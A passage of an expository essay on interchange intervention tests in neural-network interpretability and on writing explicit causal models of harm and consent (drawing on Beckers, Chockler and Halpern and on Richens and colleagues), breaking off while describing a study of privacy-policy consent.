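# Causal models and counterfactual inputs for testing how neural networks handle harm, consent and honesty

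## How an interchange intervention test works

In an interchange intervention test, the experimenter writes down a small, readable account of how a neural network might compute its answers, changes part of the network's internal state during a computation, and checks whether the answer changes as the account predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their co-authors developed it in a series of papers from 2020 onwards.

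In a plain-language introduction to this work, the Stanford AI Lab motivates it with questions about deployed systems, such as whether a network treats all groups fairly and whether it is safe to use. The tests that established the method covered simpler subjects, such as addition, equality between objects and the logic of short sentences. Harm, consent and honesty are closer to the motivating questions but much harder to test. The reason is easiest to see after working through an example in which nobody disputes anything.

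### Causal models, hidden states and abstraction

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, together with a rule for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. The rules go by the name of structural equations, or mechanisms. For adding three numbers, one such model has inputs x, y and z, an intermediate variable S and an output O:

S = x + y
O = S + z

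*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention as replacing a variable's rule with a constant. If we give the model the inputs (1, 2, 3) and force S to be 9, O is 12. The inputs x and y are still 1 and 2, but S no longer depends on them.

A neural network satisfies the same definition. It turns an input into an answer through a series of layers, computing long lists of numbers along the way. The list at any given point is called a hidden state, and its numbers are also called activations. Each number is a variable, and the network's weights supply its structural equation. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) observes that in most uses of causal models, people can argue about which real action counts as an intervention on a variable. For activations there seems to be no ambiguity, because the experimenter intervenes by overwriting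 the number.

So there are two causal models of one process, and causal abstraction is a relation between them. Write H for the small one, the high-level model, and N for the network. An alignment map τ pairs each high-level variable with some part of the hidden state and translates the numbers there into values of the variable. H is an abstraction of N under τ if, for every input b and every intervention i that the map covers,

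$$\tau\big(N_i(b)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(b)\big)$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model.

Giving the same answers as the causal model without any intervention is a far weaker condition. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) notes that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps. Finding S with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity off the activations, is also weaker. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy adder with three hidden numbers, equal to x + y, z, and x + y + z. A probe recovers x + y perfectly from the first number, but that number has no effect on the answer. The output weights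 for the first two numbers are zero, so the answer comes entirely from the third.

### One test on (x + y) + z

In a worked example from 2021, Geiger and colleagues consider a network that adds three numbers correctly. They hypothesize that it computes S = x + y as an intermediate step and stores the result at some location L in its hidden state.

1. Choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), for the network to process, and a source input, (4, 5, 6), to supply the replacement value.
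2. Run the high-level model on the source. S takes the value 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the high-level model on the base with S forced to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12. This is the counterfactual label.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activations at L.
5. Run the network on the base, overwrite the activations at L with the recorded ones, let the rest of the computation finish, and read off the answer.

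If the answer is 12, the network passes on this pair. The copying in steps 4 and 5 is the interchange intervention. The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15. The label 12 comes from a state that no input produces without intervention, in which x is 1, y is 2 and the value stored for their sum is 9.

One success is thin evidence, and this pair is thinner than it looks. Every number in the source exceeds its counterpart in the base by exactly 3, so a location that held y + z or x + z would also give 12. The Stanford AI Lab keeps the same source but takes (1, 3, 5) as the base, which separates the rival hypotheses better:

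| What L holds | Answer with base (1, 2, 3) | Answer with base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

Even the better pair gives 12 for both x and y + z, so experimenters run many pairs and must choose them carefully. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that naive sampling of source inputs can leave out crucial settings.

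The score over all pairs is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a dataset D of base and source inputs (b, s),

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b) = H_{S\leftarrow S(s)}(b)\,\Big]$$

Here L(s) is the network's activations at L on the source, S(s) is the value of S on the source, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they differ. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

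### Learning where the variable is

The test assumes that the experimenter knows where the network stores each quantity. Early work searched through groups of neurons, which fails when a network spreads one quantity over many neurons that also carry other quantities. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this problem using a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network has two hidden values and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each hidden value mixes both inputs. The hidden state is about (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and about (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1).

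Suppose we take (0, 1) as the base and copy in the first hidden number from (1, 1). If that number stood for the first input, the answer should flip to "true". It does not, because 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, even though the network gets all four ordinary inputs right. The answer does flip if we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate there, and rotate forward again. So the network does represent the first input, but along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

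Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. For a hidden state of n numbers, the experimenter picks a subspace size k and starts from a random matrix R whose k rows are perpendicular directions of unit length. If h_b and h_s are the hidden states on base and source, the intervention replaces h_b with

$$h^{*} = h_b + R^{\top}R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

This gives the k directions their source values and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. The experimenter then measures how far the network's answers across many swaps are from the counterfactual labels and adjusts R by gradient descent, keeping the network and the high-level model frozen. For the adder, the goal is to find k directions whose replacement changes the answer on (1, 2, 3) to 12 and gives the counterfactual answer on every other pair. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*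 (2025) adds that the final IIA should come from intervention data outside the training set.

A learned alignment can score much higher than a brute-force search over groups of neurons. In one task that Geiger and colleagues used in 2023, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects match, in that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The best learned alignment reached an IIA of 1.00 on the training pairs, against 0.60 for the brute-force search. Because the counterfactual labels serve as training targets, a high IIA could come from the search itself rather than from the network. The same team ran DAS on a random, untrained network that answered at chance. IIA did not rise in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. The restriction to rotations therefore matters. Sutter and colleagues showed that sufficiently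 expressive maps can align any network with any algorithm, a result that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites.

Pîslar and colleagues also tested the adder in a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. They then tried seven high-level models at each layer, one for each row of the table above except the first. Up through layer 4, they could swap x, y and z separately. At layer 11, they could swap only the full sum. In between, x + y fitted only partially, but better than y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. The full-sum model scored perfectly at every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because it includes no intermediate step. Its only variable is the answer itself, so its high score is not evidence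 of how GPT-2 computes the sum.

### What the test needs and what it can do without

People often take the test to require an agreed algorithm and pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one respect. Strictly, it requires neither.

The IIA formula uses only the high-level model's output after the swap. The model could compute S by adding y to x, by counting upwards from x, or by looking it up in a table, and the labels and score would be the same. Mueller and colleagues use this freedom in their high-level model for multiple-choice questions. The model has a variable for the position of the correct answer and sets it with a lookup table from questions to positions, so they did not have to model how one works out the answer to a science question. The model does have to specify how the variable affects the output. If the position is set to 3, the output must be whichever symbol is third in the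 base question. In principle, an experimenter could keep only a list of bases, sources and labels and discard the equations. Two people who defined harm differently but agreed on every label would therefore be running the same test.

Because the test ignores inner steps, it can miss differences between the network and the high-level model. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues tested a fine-tuned language model that judged whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second. The sentences differed in one word ("The people are not playing sitars" and the same with "instruments"). IIA was perfect for a variable that records whether one word entails the other. But the researchers could also split the representation, almost perfectly, into one part for each word. The network represented the identities of the two words, where the high-level model had a single relation, and IIA alone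 did not reveal this difference.

The test requires known values for the variables. For a single swap, the experimenter needs the value of S on the source and of z on the base. Over a whole dataset, any input may serve in either role and any variable may be the target, so in practice every input needs a value for every variable. The alignment map also depends on these values. In the 2025 account, Geiger and colleagues build the translation for an intermediate variable by running both models on the same input and pairing the activations at L with the variable's value. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values, the abstraction fails. An input with a wrong value for S can also put a wrong label on every pair in which it is the source.

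The test does not require minimal pairs. It works with the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), which differ in every position. In a task about attributes of cities, Mueller and colleagues took half of their source inputs from random Wikipedia sentences that mention the city.

The demand for minimal pairs comes from activation patching, which uses the same copying operation as an interchange intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the two names as near-synonyms, though some researchers also use "patching" for setting activations to zero or adding noise. In the set-up that *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes, the researcher runs the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version of it, copies a component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, and measures how far the answer moves back toward the clean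 one. Unlike an interchange intervention test, this set-up has no explicit high-level model to supply a label, so the contrast between the two prompts has to define what the experiment tests. If the researcher copies whole activations, the copy includes every difference between the prompts that passes through that component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly finds patching most informative when the inputs differ in a controlled way, and counts the joint patching of correlated variables among its main risks.

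Addition shows the trade-off. Suppose L holds both S and z. Copying all of L from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 15 instead of the expected 12, so the test fails even though L holds S. If the source is (4, 5, 3) instead, z matches the base and the same copy gives 12. But 12 is also the source's own answer, so a location that holds only the total would pass this test too. To separate S from z and from the total, the experimenter needs sources that differ in several respects and a way to copy only part of the activation. Results in *MIB* support this. For the answer-position variable in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, DAS averaged an IIA of 77% across layers on simple multiple-choice questions, compared with 44% for copying the whole activation.

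One reason to prefer similar inputs still applies when the intervention is on a learned subspace. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also reports that Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the two sets of activations. More similar inputs are therefore preferable, but the test does not require them to differ in exactly one respect.

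### Cheap labels, cheap values

Arithmetic easily meets both requirements. Everyone agrees that S + z is 12 when S is 9 and z is 3, and the sum is just as clear for combinations of values that no input produces. Researchers can also choose the values first and then write inputs that have them. Mueller and colleagues put all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers into six sentence templates, which gave them about 75,000 questions for which they could compute every digit and every carry.

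Language works the same way if the sentences are simple. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" comes from a template with slots for the names, and the benchmark has 40,000 like it. For the example with sitars and instruments, a five-line program computes the label by checking whether one word entails the other and reversing the result if there is a "not".

A network can fail a test even when the test is easy to build. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gets 96% of the benchmark's addition questions right, but the best alignment for a "carry the one" variable reached an IIA of only 65%, and Gemma-2 stayed at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form that linear methods miss. A failure on addition is informative because the labels are not in doubt, so the fault lies with either the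 hypothesis about the network or the search for the variable.

We lose this assurance when a concept is value-laden, meaning that applying it involves evaluation as well as description. Imagine a network that judges whether a surgeon wronged a patient, and a high-level model with a variable for consent. The patient agreed to the operation in the base story but not in the source story. The counterfactual label is the verdict on the base story with consent removed and everything else unchanged. That verdict may depend on whether the patient would have died without surgery, and competent judges may disagree about it.

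Someone also has to read each story and decide the values of its variables. If a patient signs a form after a half-minute explanation, no template settles whether "consent" is present. Readers can disagree about a variable's value while agreeing about whether the act was wrong, or the reverse. Two readers may agree that the patient never really consented but disagree about whether an emergency operation wronged him. Two others may agree that the surgeon did wrong but disagree about whether the patient gave no consent or gave consent that was worthless.

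## Writing a causal model of harm

Getting a counterfactual label for the surgeon and the patient requires an explicit rule for reaching a verdict from the facts of a story. Philosophers have proposed many such rules for harm, and in 2022 two research teams wrote their own as causal models. The rules agree about most thefts and broken legs, so an experimenter who wants to know which rule a network follows has to test it on the small set of awkward cases where they disagree.

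### Better off without it

The usual starting point is the counterfactual comparative account. As stated in *Harm* (Hanna, 2015), it says that an event harms someone overall if and only if she would be better off in the closest possible world without it. A theft harms its victim because she would otherwise still have her money. An advantage of the account is that it needs no list of bad conditions. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) points out that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though owning the other half is not a bad condition to be in.

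The comparative account has trouble with cases where a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him had he still been alive. He would have died even without the heart attack, so on the comparative account the heart attack did him no harm, which seems wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of preemption, because the heart attack preempts the cannonball.

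The account also implies harm where there seems to be none. In one example, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him. Most people would rather say that Batman failed to benefit Robin, and this mismatch is called the problem of omission.

Whether an event counts as harm also depends on the baseline, the alternative it is compared with. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, though he could also have left Batman alone. Batman is better off than if both eyes had been sprayed but worse off than if neither had.

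Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that the choice of baseline can lead a doctor in a circle. They invent three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| no treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
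| weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Trials cannot show what would have happened to the same patient under another option, so they can only put upper and lower bounds on the share of patients a treatment harms. In Sawant and Stensrud's example, the bounds are enough to establish that at least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore move from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm most patients compared with no treatment. The example is little evidence of how often real treatments form such circles, because Sawant and Stensrud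 chose the numbers to produce one, and the result requires graded outcomes and more than two options.

Bradley thought the problems of preemption and omission were serious enough to abandon the concept of harm. Beckers and colleagues quote his 2012 argument that the comparative account faces counterexamples that look fatal, that no alternative has caught on, and that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" which better-behaved notions should replace. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* repeats his phrase that harm should "go the way of phlogiston", then offers a new definition in terms of negative influence on well-being.

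Other philosophers have also kept trying to define harm, and they disagree about what to compare the victim's condition with. Northcott's *Harm and causation* (2015) keeps a counterfactual contrast but requires that something cause the victim to be worse off. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* counts both a loss of well-being over time and the mere presence of ill-being as harm. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) uses a historical baseline. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account and argues that it can classify some acts as harmful without making that verdict relative to a comparison.

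Bradley's argument is about moral theory, and an interchange intervention test can still be used if it is right. Even if the concept of harm is a jumble, a network that learned the word from human writing has some procedure for answering questions about it. That procedure may be as mixed as the concept, in which case no single causal model would fit the network across all stories. An experimenter could also drop the word, as Bradley advises, and ask the network separately whether the victim would have been better off otherwise and whether the act caused the death. Both questions are easier to label than "Was this harmful?"

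### Beckers, Chockler and Halpern: a default utility

Beckers and colleagues keep the word "harm" but revise its definition in two ways. They replace the test of whether someone would have been better off without an event with a broader account of causation, which also counts the event as a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome. They also add a threshold below which an outcome can count as harm.

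The account of causation comes from earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl. It is contrastive, meaning that it always concerns one event rather than another. In a given causal model and situation, X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of φ rather than φ′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happen.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w produces φ′, and φ′ is incompatible with φ.
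- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X would meet the other conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary "but-for" test, which X = x passes if φ would not have happened without it. Holding some variables at their actual values lets the definition handle preemption. In the Batman example, the cannonball doesn't kill him, since he is already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball doesn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

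To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues add an outcome variable O, a utility function u that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and a default utility d. The event X = x, which leads to outcome o, harms a person if there is an alternative x′ such that:

- **H1.** u(o) < d.
- **H2.** For some outcome o′, X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

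For *strict* harm they add a further condition:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome of changing X to x′ and holding nothing fixed.

When Batman keeps the golf clubs, he causes Robin to be without clubs, so H2 holds. But if the default is the utility of having no clubs, Robin's utility is not below it, so H1 fails and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were instead Batman's long-serving caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default would plausibly be the utility of having clubs, and Batman would have harmed him.

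H3 matters when a self-driving car steers its passenger, Bob, into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car on the highway. The utilities are 0.5 for Bob's injury, 0 for the collision and 1 for being uninjured. The self-driving car never actually hits the stationary one. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the swerve, Bob is uninjured, so the swerve harmed him, given a default utility of 1. It did not strictly harm him, because without the swerve he would really have had the worse crash. Bob disagrees, and the dispute is over which values the variable for the car's action can take. He thinks the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If we add "alert the driver" to those values and accept his view of his driving, the swerve strictly harms him.

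This definition only delivers yes or no. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend it to degrees of harm.

### Richens, Beard and Thompson: a default action

Richens and colleagues begin with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it doesn't kill anyone who would have lived untreated.

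To capture the difference, they define harm relative to a default action ā. If an agent does a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

For each outcome y* that the default action might have produced for the same person, the formula calculates how much utility the person lost. It weights each loss by the probability of y* given what actually happened, then adds up the weighted losses. The maximum with 0 keeps gains in some possibilities from cancelling losses in others. With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

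Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful when it lowers expected utility compared with the standard of care. This definition rules out circular rankings, but it cannot distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2 if only survival matters. The result also depends heavily on the utility function. For the tuberculosis patient, they give two utility functions that put the six outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite rankings of the three options.

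Richens and colleagues call the full set of inputs a harm query. Beckers and colleagues ask for a different set:

| The user supplies | Beckers and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| a causal model | variables, their possible values, equations | the same, with probabilities for unknown factors |
| a measure of well-being | utility of each outcome | utility of each action, context and outcome |
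| a comparison | a default utility | a default action or policy |
| a restriction on causes | none | optionally, which causal paths to count |

Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for the default in the third row and do not expect a unique correct model. Richens and colleagues also leave the default action to the practitioner and argue that the context usually implies it. For example, the default might be giving a placebo in a trial, following the clinical guidelines in a negligence case, or doing nothing for a bystander with no duty of care. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also measures the harm of an AI system's decision against a baseline decision.

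The choice between a default utility and a default action changes verdicts even in simple cases. H2 allows a comparison with any alternative in the model, so if the doctor could have given either treatment, Treatment 1 can be compared with Treatment 2. Of all patients, 16% would die on Treatment 1 but live on Treatment 2 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, since Richens and colleagues treat the factors behind recovery as independent). With survival as the default, Treatment 1 harms those patients. Richens and colleagues object that doctors would call Treatment 1 less effective for those patients, and would reserve "harmful" for a treatment that does worse than no treatment.

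### The refugee camp

Beckers and colleagues sketch a case of preemption with higher stakes. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. Two camps lie close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugee camp by mistake. Intuitively, the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would all have died anyway.

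Let B be 1 if the drone bombs the refugees, A be 1 if the rebels are ready to attack, and D be 1 if the refugees die. The simplest causal model has a single equation:

D = B ∨ A

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Suppose B and A are both 1. If we set B to 0, D is still 1, so the but-for test finds no harm. With "do not bomb" as the default action and utilities of 1 for life and 0 for death, the formula from Richens and colleagues gives max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. If A is 0, the same calculation gives 1. So the but-for verdict on whether the drone harmed the refugees, H, is

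H = B ∧ ¬A

To apply AC2 we need to separate the two ways of dying, as Beckers and colleagues do for Batman. Let S be 1 if the bomb kills the refugees and K be 1 if the rebels do:

S = B
K = A ∧ ¬S
D = S ∨ K

With B and A both 1, S is 1, K is 0 and D is 1. Hold K at its actual value of 0 and set B to 0. Now S is 0 and D is 0, so the bombing caused the deaths. If the default is the utility of being alive, H1 and H2 both hold. If A is 0, the ordinary but-for test is enough. The actual-causation verdict is therefore

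H = B

The verdict depends on the extra variables as much as on the definition of causation. The one-equation model has no K to hold fixed, so B = 1 fails AC2 when A is 1. Richens and colleagues' framework can also give a verdict of harm, if the user sets the formula to ignore the path from the bombing to the rebels' attack. The user's choice of paths therefore determines the verdict.

The equations for S, K and D describe events in a camp. The high-level model in an interchange intervention test has to describe how a network reaches its answer, so the experimenter needs the two equations for H, with B and A as inputs. She asks the network whether the drone harmed the refugees and copies one variable at a time from a source story:

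| Base story | Swap | But-for model: H = B ∧ ¬A | Actual-causation model: H = B |
|---|---|---|---|
| bombing, no planned attack | A from 0 to 1 | harm → no harm | harm → harm |
| no bombing, planned attack | B from 0 to 1 | no harm → no harm | no harm → harm |
| no bombing, no planned attack | B from 0 to 1 | no harm → harm | no harm → harm |

The two models make different predictions about the swap of A. If the network's answer changes to "no harm", the actual-causation model has failed on this pair. If the answer remains "harm", the result is less clear. Planned attacks may not affect the network's judgment of harm, or the copied activations may not have contained A. The swaps of B help with this. Both models predict a change when no attack is planned, so the experimenter can use that swap to check whether she has found B. Once she has, she can make the same swap in the story with a planned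 attack, where only the actual-causation model predicts a change.

The models disagree only when B and A are both 1. An experimenter could also tell them apart by giving the network an ordinary story with both a bombing and a planned attack and noting its answer. The swap adds evidence about how the network reaches that answer, because it tests whether a stored value for the planned attack affects the verdict.

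A network could also match H = B for a poor reason, such as answering "harm" whenever a story contains a bomb. The equation simplifies to H = B only because S always equals B in the model. If the bomb is a dud and the rebels then kill everyone, B is still 1, but S is 0 and K is 1, and no choice of W makes the bombing a cause of the deaths. The actual-causation label is then "no harm", but a network that reacts to bombs would still answer "harm".

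### Same equations, different verdicts

Neither equation for H will match people's judgements everywhere, because people sometimes judge two stories differently when the causal structure is the same. In one story from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before a better thief can take $2, and her theft makes the second impossible. In another, Bob's captor is about to torture him to death, and Alice, who cannot stop it, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. The two stories have identical equations, but intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the robbery.

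Richens and colleagues conclude that the word "harm" covers two quantities. Direct harm ignores the effect of Alice's act on the other person, and total harm includes it. People have direct harm in mind for the robbery and total harm for the shooting. Psychologists have found, relatedly, that people attribute harm more readily to a direct cause than to a side effect. Beckers and colleagues reply that modellers who can choose paths freely can tailor the result, and they want a principled way to choose.

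Their own definition has the opposite weakness. It allows any set W to be held fixed, so it can be satisfied by one that nobody cares about. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while an officer watches. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire and let the officer attempt the rescue, the soldier lives. The definition therefore counts the officer's inaction as a cause of the death and, by H1 and H2, as a harm to the soldier, even though he would have died either way.

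Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, accept that cases like this remain unsolved. They describe an officer with two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who always does the opposite of what the officer orders. Whether or not the officer gives the order to shoot, one soldier fires and the victim dies. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death if he gave the order, but much less so if he withheld it. They note that researchers often use norms to distinguish such cases, and they set the problem aside as one about causation in general.

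An experimenter cannot set this aside as easily, because she needs a label for each story. If her high-level model contains only causal variables, stories with the same equations and utilities get the same label, and she will mark a network wrong for distinguishing between stories that people also distinguish. She can add a variable for what the officer ought to do, but then the model of harm includes a moral judgement as an input, and someone has to supply its value.

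### Is an open default a feature?

Such judgements already enter the definition through the default utility, d. Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about d and regard this as an advantage of their definition, because it shows exactly where the disagreement lies. This claim holds up better for one of the two medical disputes they mention than for the other.

In one dispute, an image-reading system overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. Her family and the hospital agree that she would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis, and presumably also that living would have been better for her, so H2 holds for both. They disagree only about the default utility, d. The family sets d to the utility of surviving, so H1 holds. The hospital argues that the system is more accurate than human readers overall, that using it is therefore the best policy, and that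 only outcomes possible under this policy should count. It sets d no higher than the utility of what happened, so H1 fails.

The other dispute concerns a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. Suppose the only outcomes are death and continued life in pain. If death is better for the patient, H2 fails, and the doctor has done no harm whatever the default is. The default matters only if the patient is worse off dead, which many defenders of euthanasia would deny. In this simple model, Beckers and colleagues are therefore wrong to trace the disagreement to the default, though their definition makes it easy to see that the two sides disagree about the utility function. The default would matter more in a richer model, for instance one in which the doctor could have relieved the pain.

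Leaving the default open also makes it easy to choose one that gives the verdict we want. Richens and colleagues imagine that Bob has $1, that Alice steals some money from him, and that Eve takes pity and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with the $1 he started with, so if the default is $1, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To count it as harm, we have to set the default higher than what Bob ever had, and there seems to be no reason to do that except to get the desired answer. The same problem can arise when testing a network. An experimenter who adjusts the default d after seeing the network's answers can make almost any pattern look like a concept of harm, so she has to fix d for every story before running the swaps.

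The default d is easy to set in some stories. Beckers and colleagues compare a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips and nearly always gets them, with a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one. In both stories, a customer leaves no tip. The causal structure and the utilities are the same, and only the default differs, so an experimenter can treat d as a variable and copy it from the American story into the European one. The European label then changes from "no harm" to "harm". Under the plain comparative account, both customers harmed their waiters, so the swap should not change the label.

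The tumour case does not allow this, because the family and the hospital would read the same story and enter different values for d. An experimenter can write an exact model for each and include both in the set of rival models she tests. If the network's answers fit the family's model, she learns which default the network applies to this patient. She still needs another reason to prefer the family's default to the hospital's.

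## Writing a causal model of consent

Consent seems easier to model than harm because writers on ethics and law largely agree on a short list of conditions for valid consent, while philosophers disagree about what harm is. The list translates directly into an equation. But ordinary people don't apply the list as written, and a network trained on their writing may follow their version instead.

The causal model should output whether the consent was valid, which is a narrower question than whether the act was right. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives an example in which you let someone borrow your car to catch a flight. Your consent releases the borrower from a duty not to take the car, but taking it might still be wrong, for instance if the trip matters little and you need the car. So in the surgeon case, the experimenter should ask the network whether the patient validly consented,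 and ask in a separate test whether the surgeon wronged him.

### The standard conditions

The standard account, as Sommers describes it in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), requires a person to consent knowingly, competently and freely. Fraud undermines knowledge, incapacity undermines competence, and coercion undermines freedom. If any of the three is missing, the person has merely assented, meaning she has said yes without waiving any right. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. It doesn't mention competence, but it does require a sign of agreement.

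Let C be 1 if the person is competent to decide, I be 1 if she is informed, and U be 1 if she is uncoerced. The textbook model of validity, V, is

V = C ∧ I ∧ U

Setting the values of all three variables takes judgement. Competence, for example, depends on the decision being made. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, point out that a person may be able to decide about her treatment but not about joining a clinical trial, which can be harder to understand. Assessors at the US National Institutes of Health therefore test whether people understand the particular study they might join. Knowing only that a patient in a story has mild dementia is not enough to set C.

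Being informed is a matter of degree. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* observes that people can validly agree to take an experimental drug despite knowing little about it, but argues that nobody can validly consent to an act they understand nothing about. The experimenter has to set a threshold for consent somewhere between understanding nothing and understanding a little.

Deciding whether someone was coerced requires a moral judgement. DeGrazia and Millum describe a pharmacist who refuses to hand over medicine without a bribe. The patient is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, but they still count the demand as a threat, because carrying it out would leave him worse off than he should be. By contrast, a surgeon who truthfully tells a patient that he will die without an operation is not coercing him, although the choice has the same form as a robber's "Your money or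 your life!" To set U, the experimenter has to decide what the patient was entitled to, much as someone had to choose the default utility for harm.

### A state of mind or a signal?

The textbook model also takes for granted that the person agreed, and theorists dispute what agreeing consists of. On one view, consent is a state of mind. On another, it is an act that communicates something to others, and a hybrid view requires both. Let M be 1 if the person is willing and T be 1 if she expresses agreement:

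| Story | State of mind: M | Communicative act: T | Both: M ∧ T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient wants the operation but has told nobody | consent | no consent | no consent |
| The patient nods but inwardly refuses | no consent | consent | no consent |
| The patient wants the operation and says so | consent | consent | consent |

The law is divided too. Sommers reports that some jurisdictions look for a mental state of acquiescence and others for its expression.

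Part of the dispute concerns what consent is for. Many writers think its main value is that it gives people control over what others may do to them. This idea can support the view that consent is a private decision, since such a decision is fully the person's own, or the view that consent must be communicated, since nobody else can act on a decision they don't know about. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (2022) argues that the focus on control is inadequate, and that consent also enables a kind of interaction that is valuable in itself. That seems to favour the view that consent must be communicated, since two people can hardly interact on shared terms if one of them keeps her agreement to herself.

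An experimenter can test which view a network follows by swapping T while keeping M fixed, or the reverse. She can also avoid the question, as Sommers does, by using only stories in which the person both thinks and says yes. Agreement then has the same value in every story, so the three-variable model is enough.

### What a click records

Agreement is easy to record, but a recorded yes may not be informed consent. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured how much a yes reveals about understanding. They asked 293 parents of young children to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent read the same privacy policy in one of six designs and then took a six-question quiz on its terms. Parents passed if they answered at least five questions correctly.

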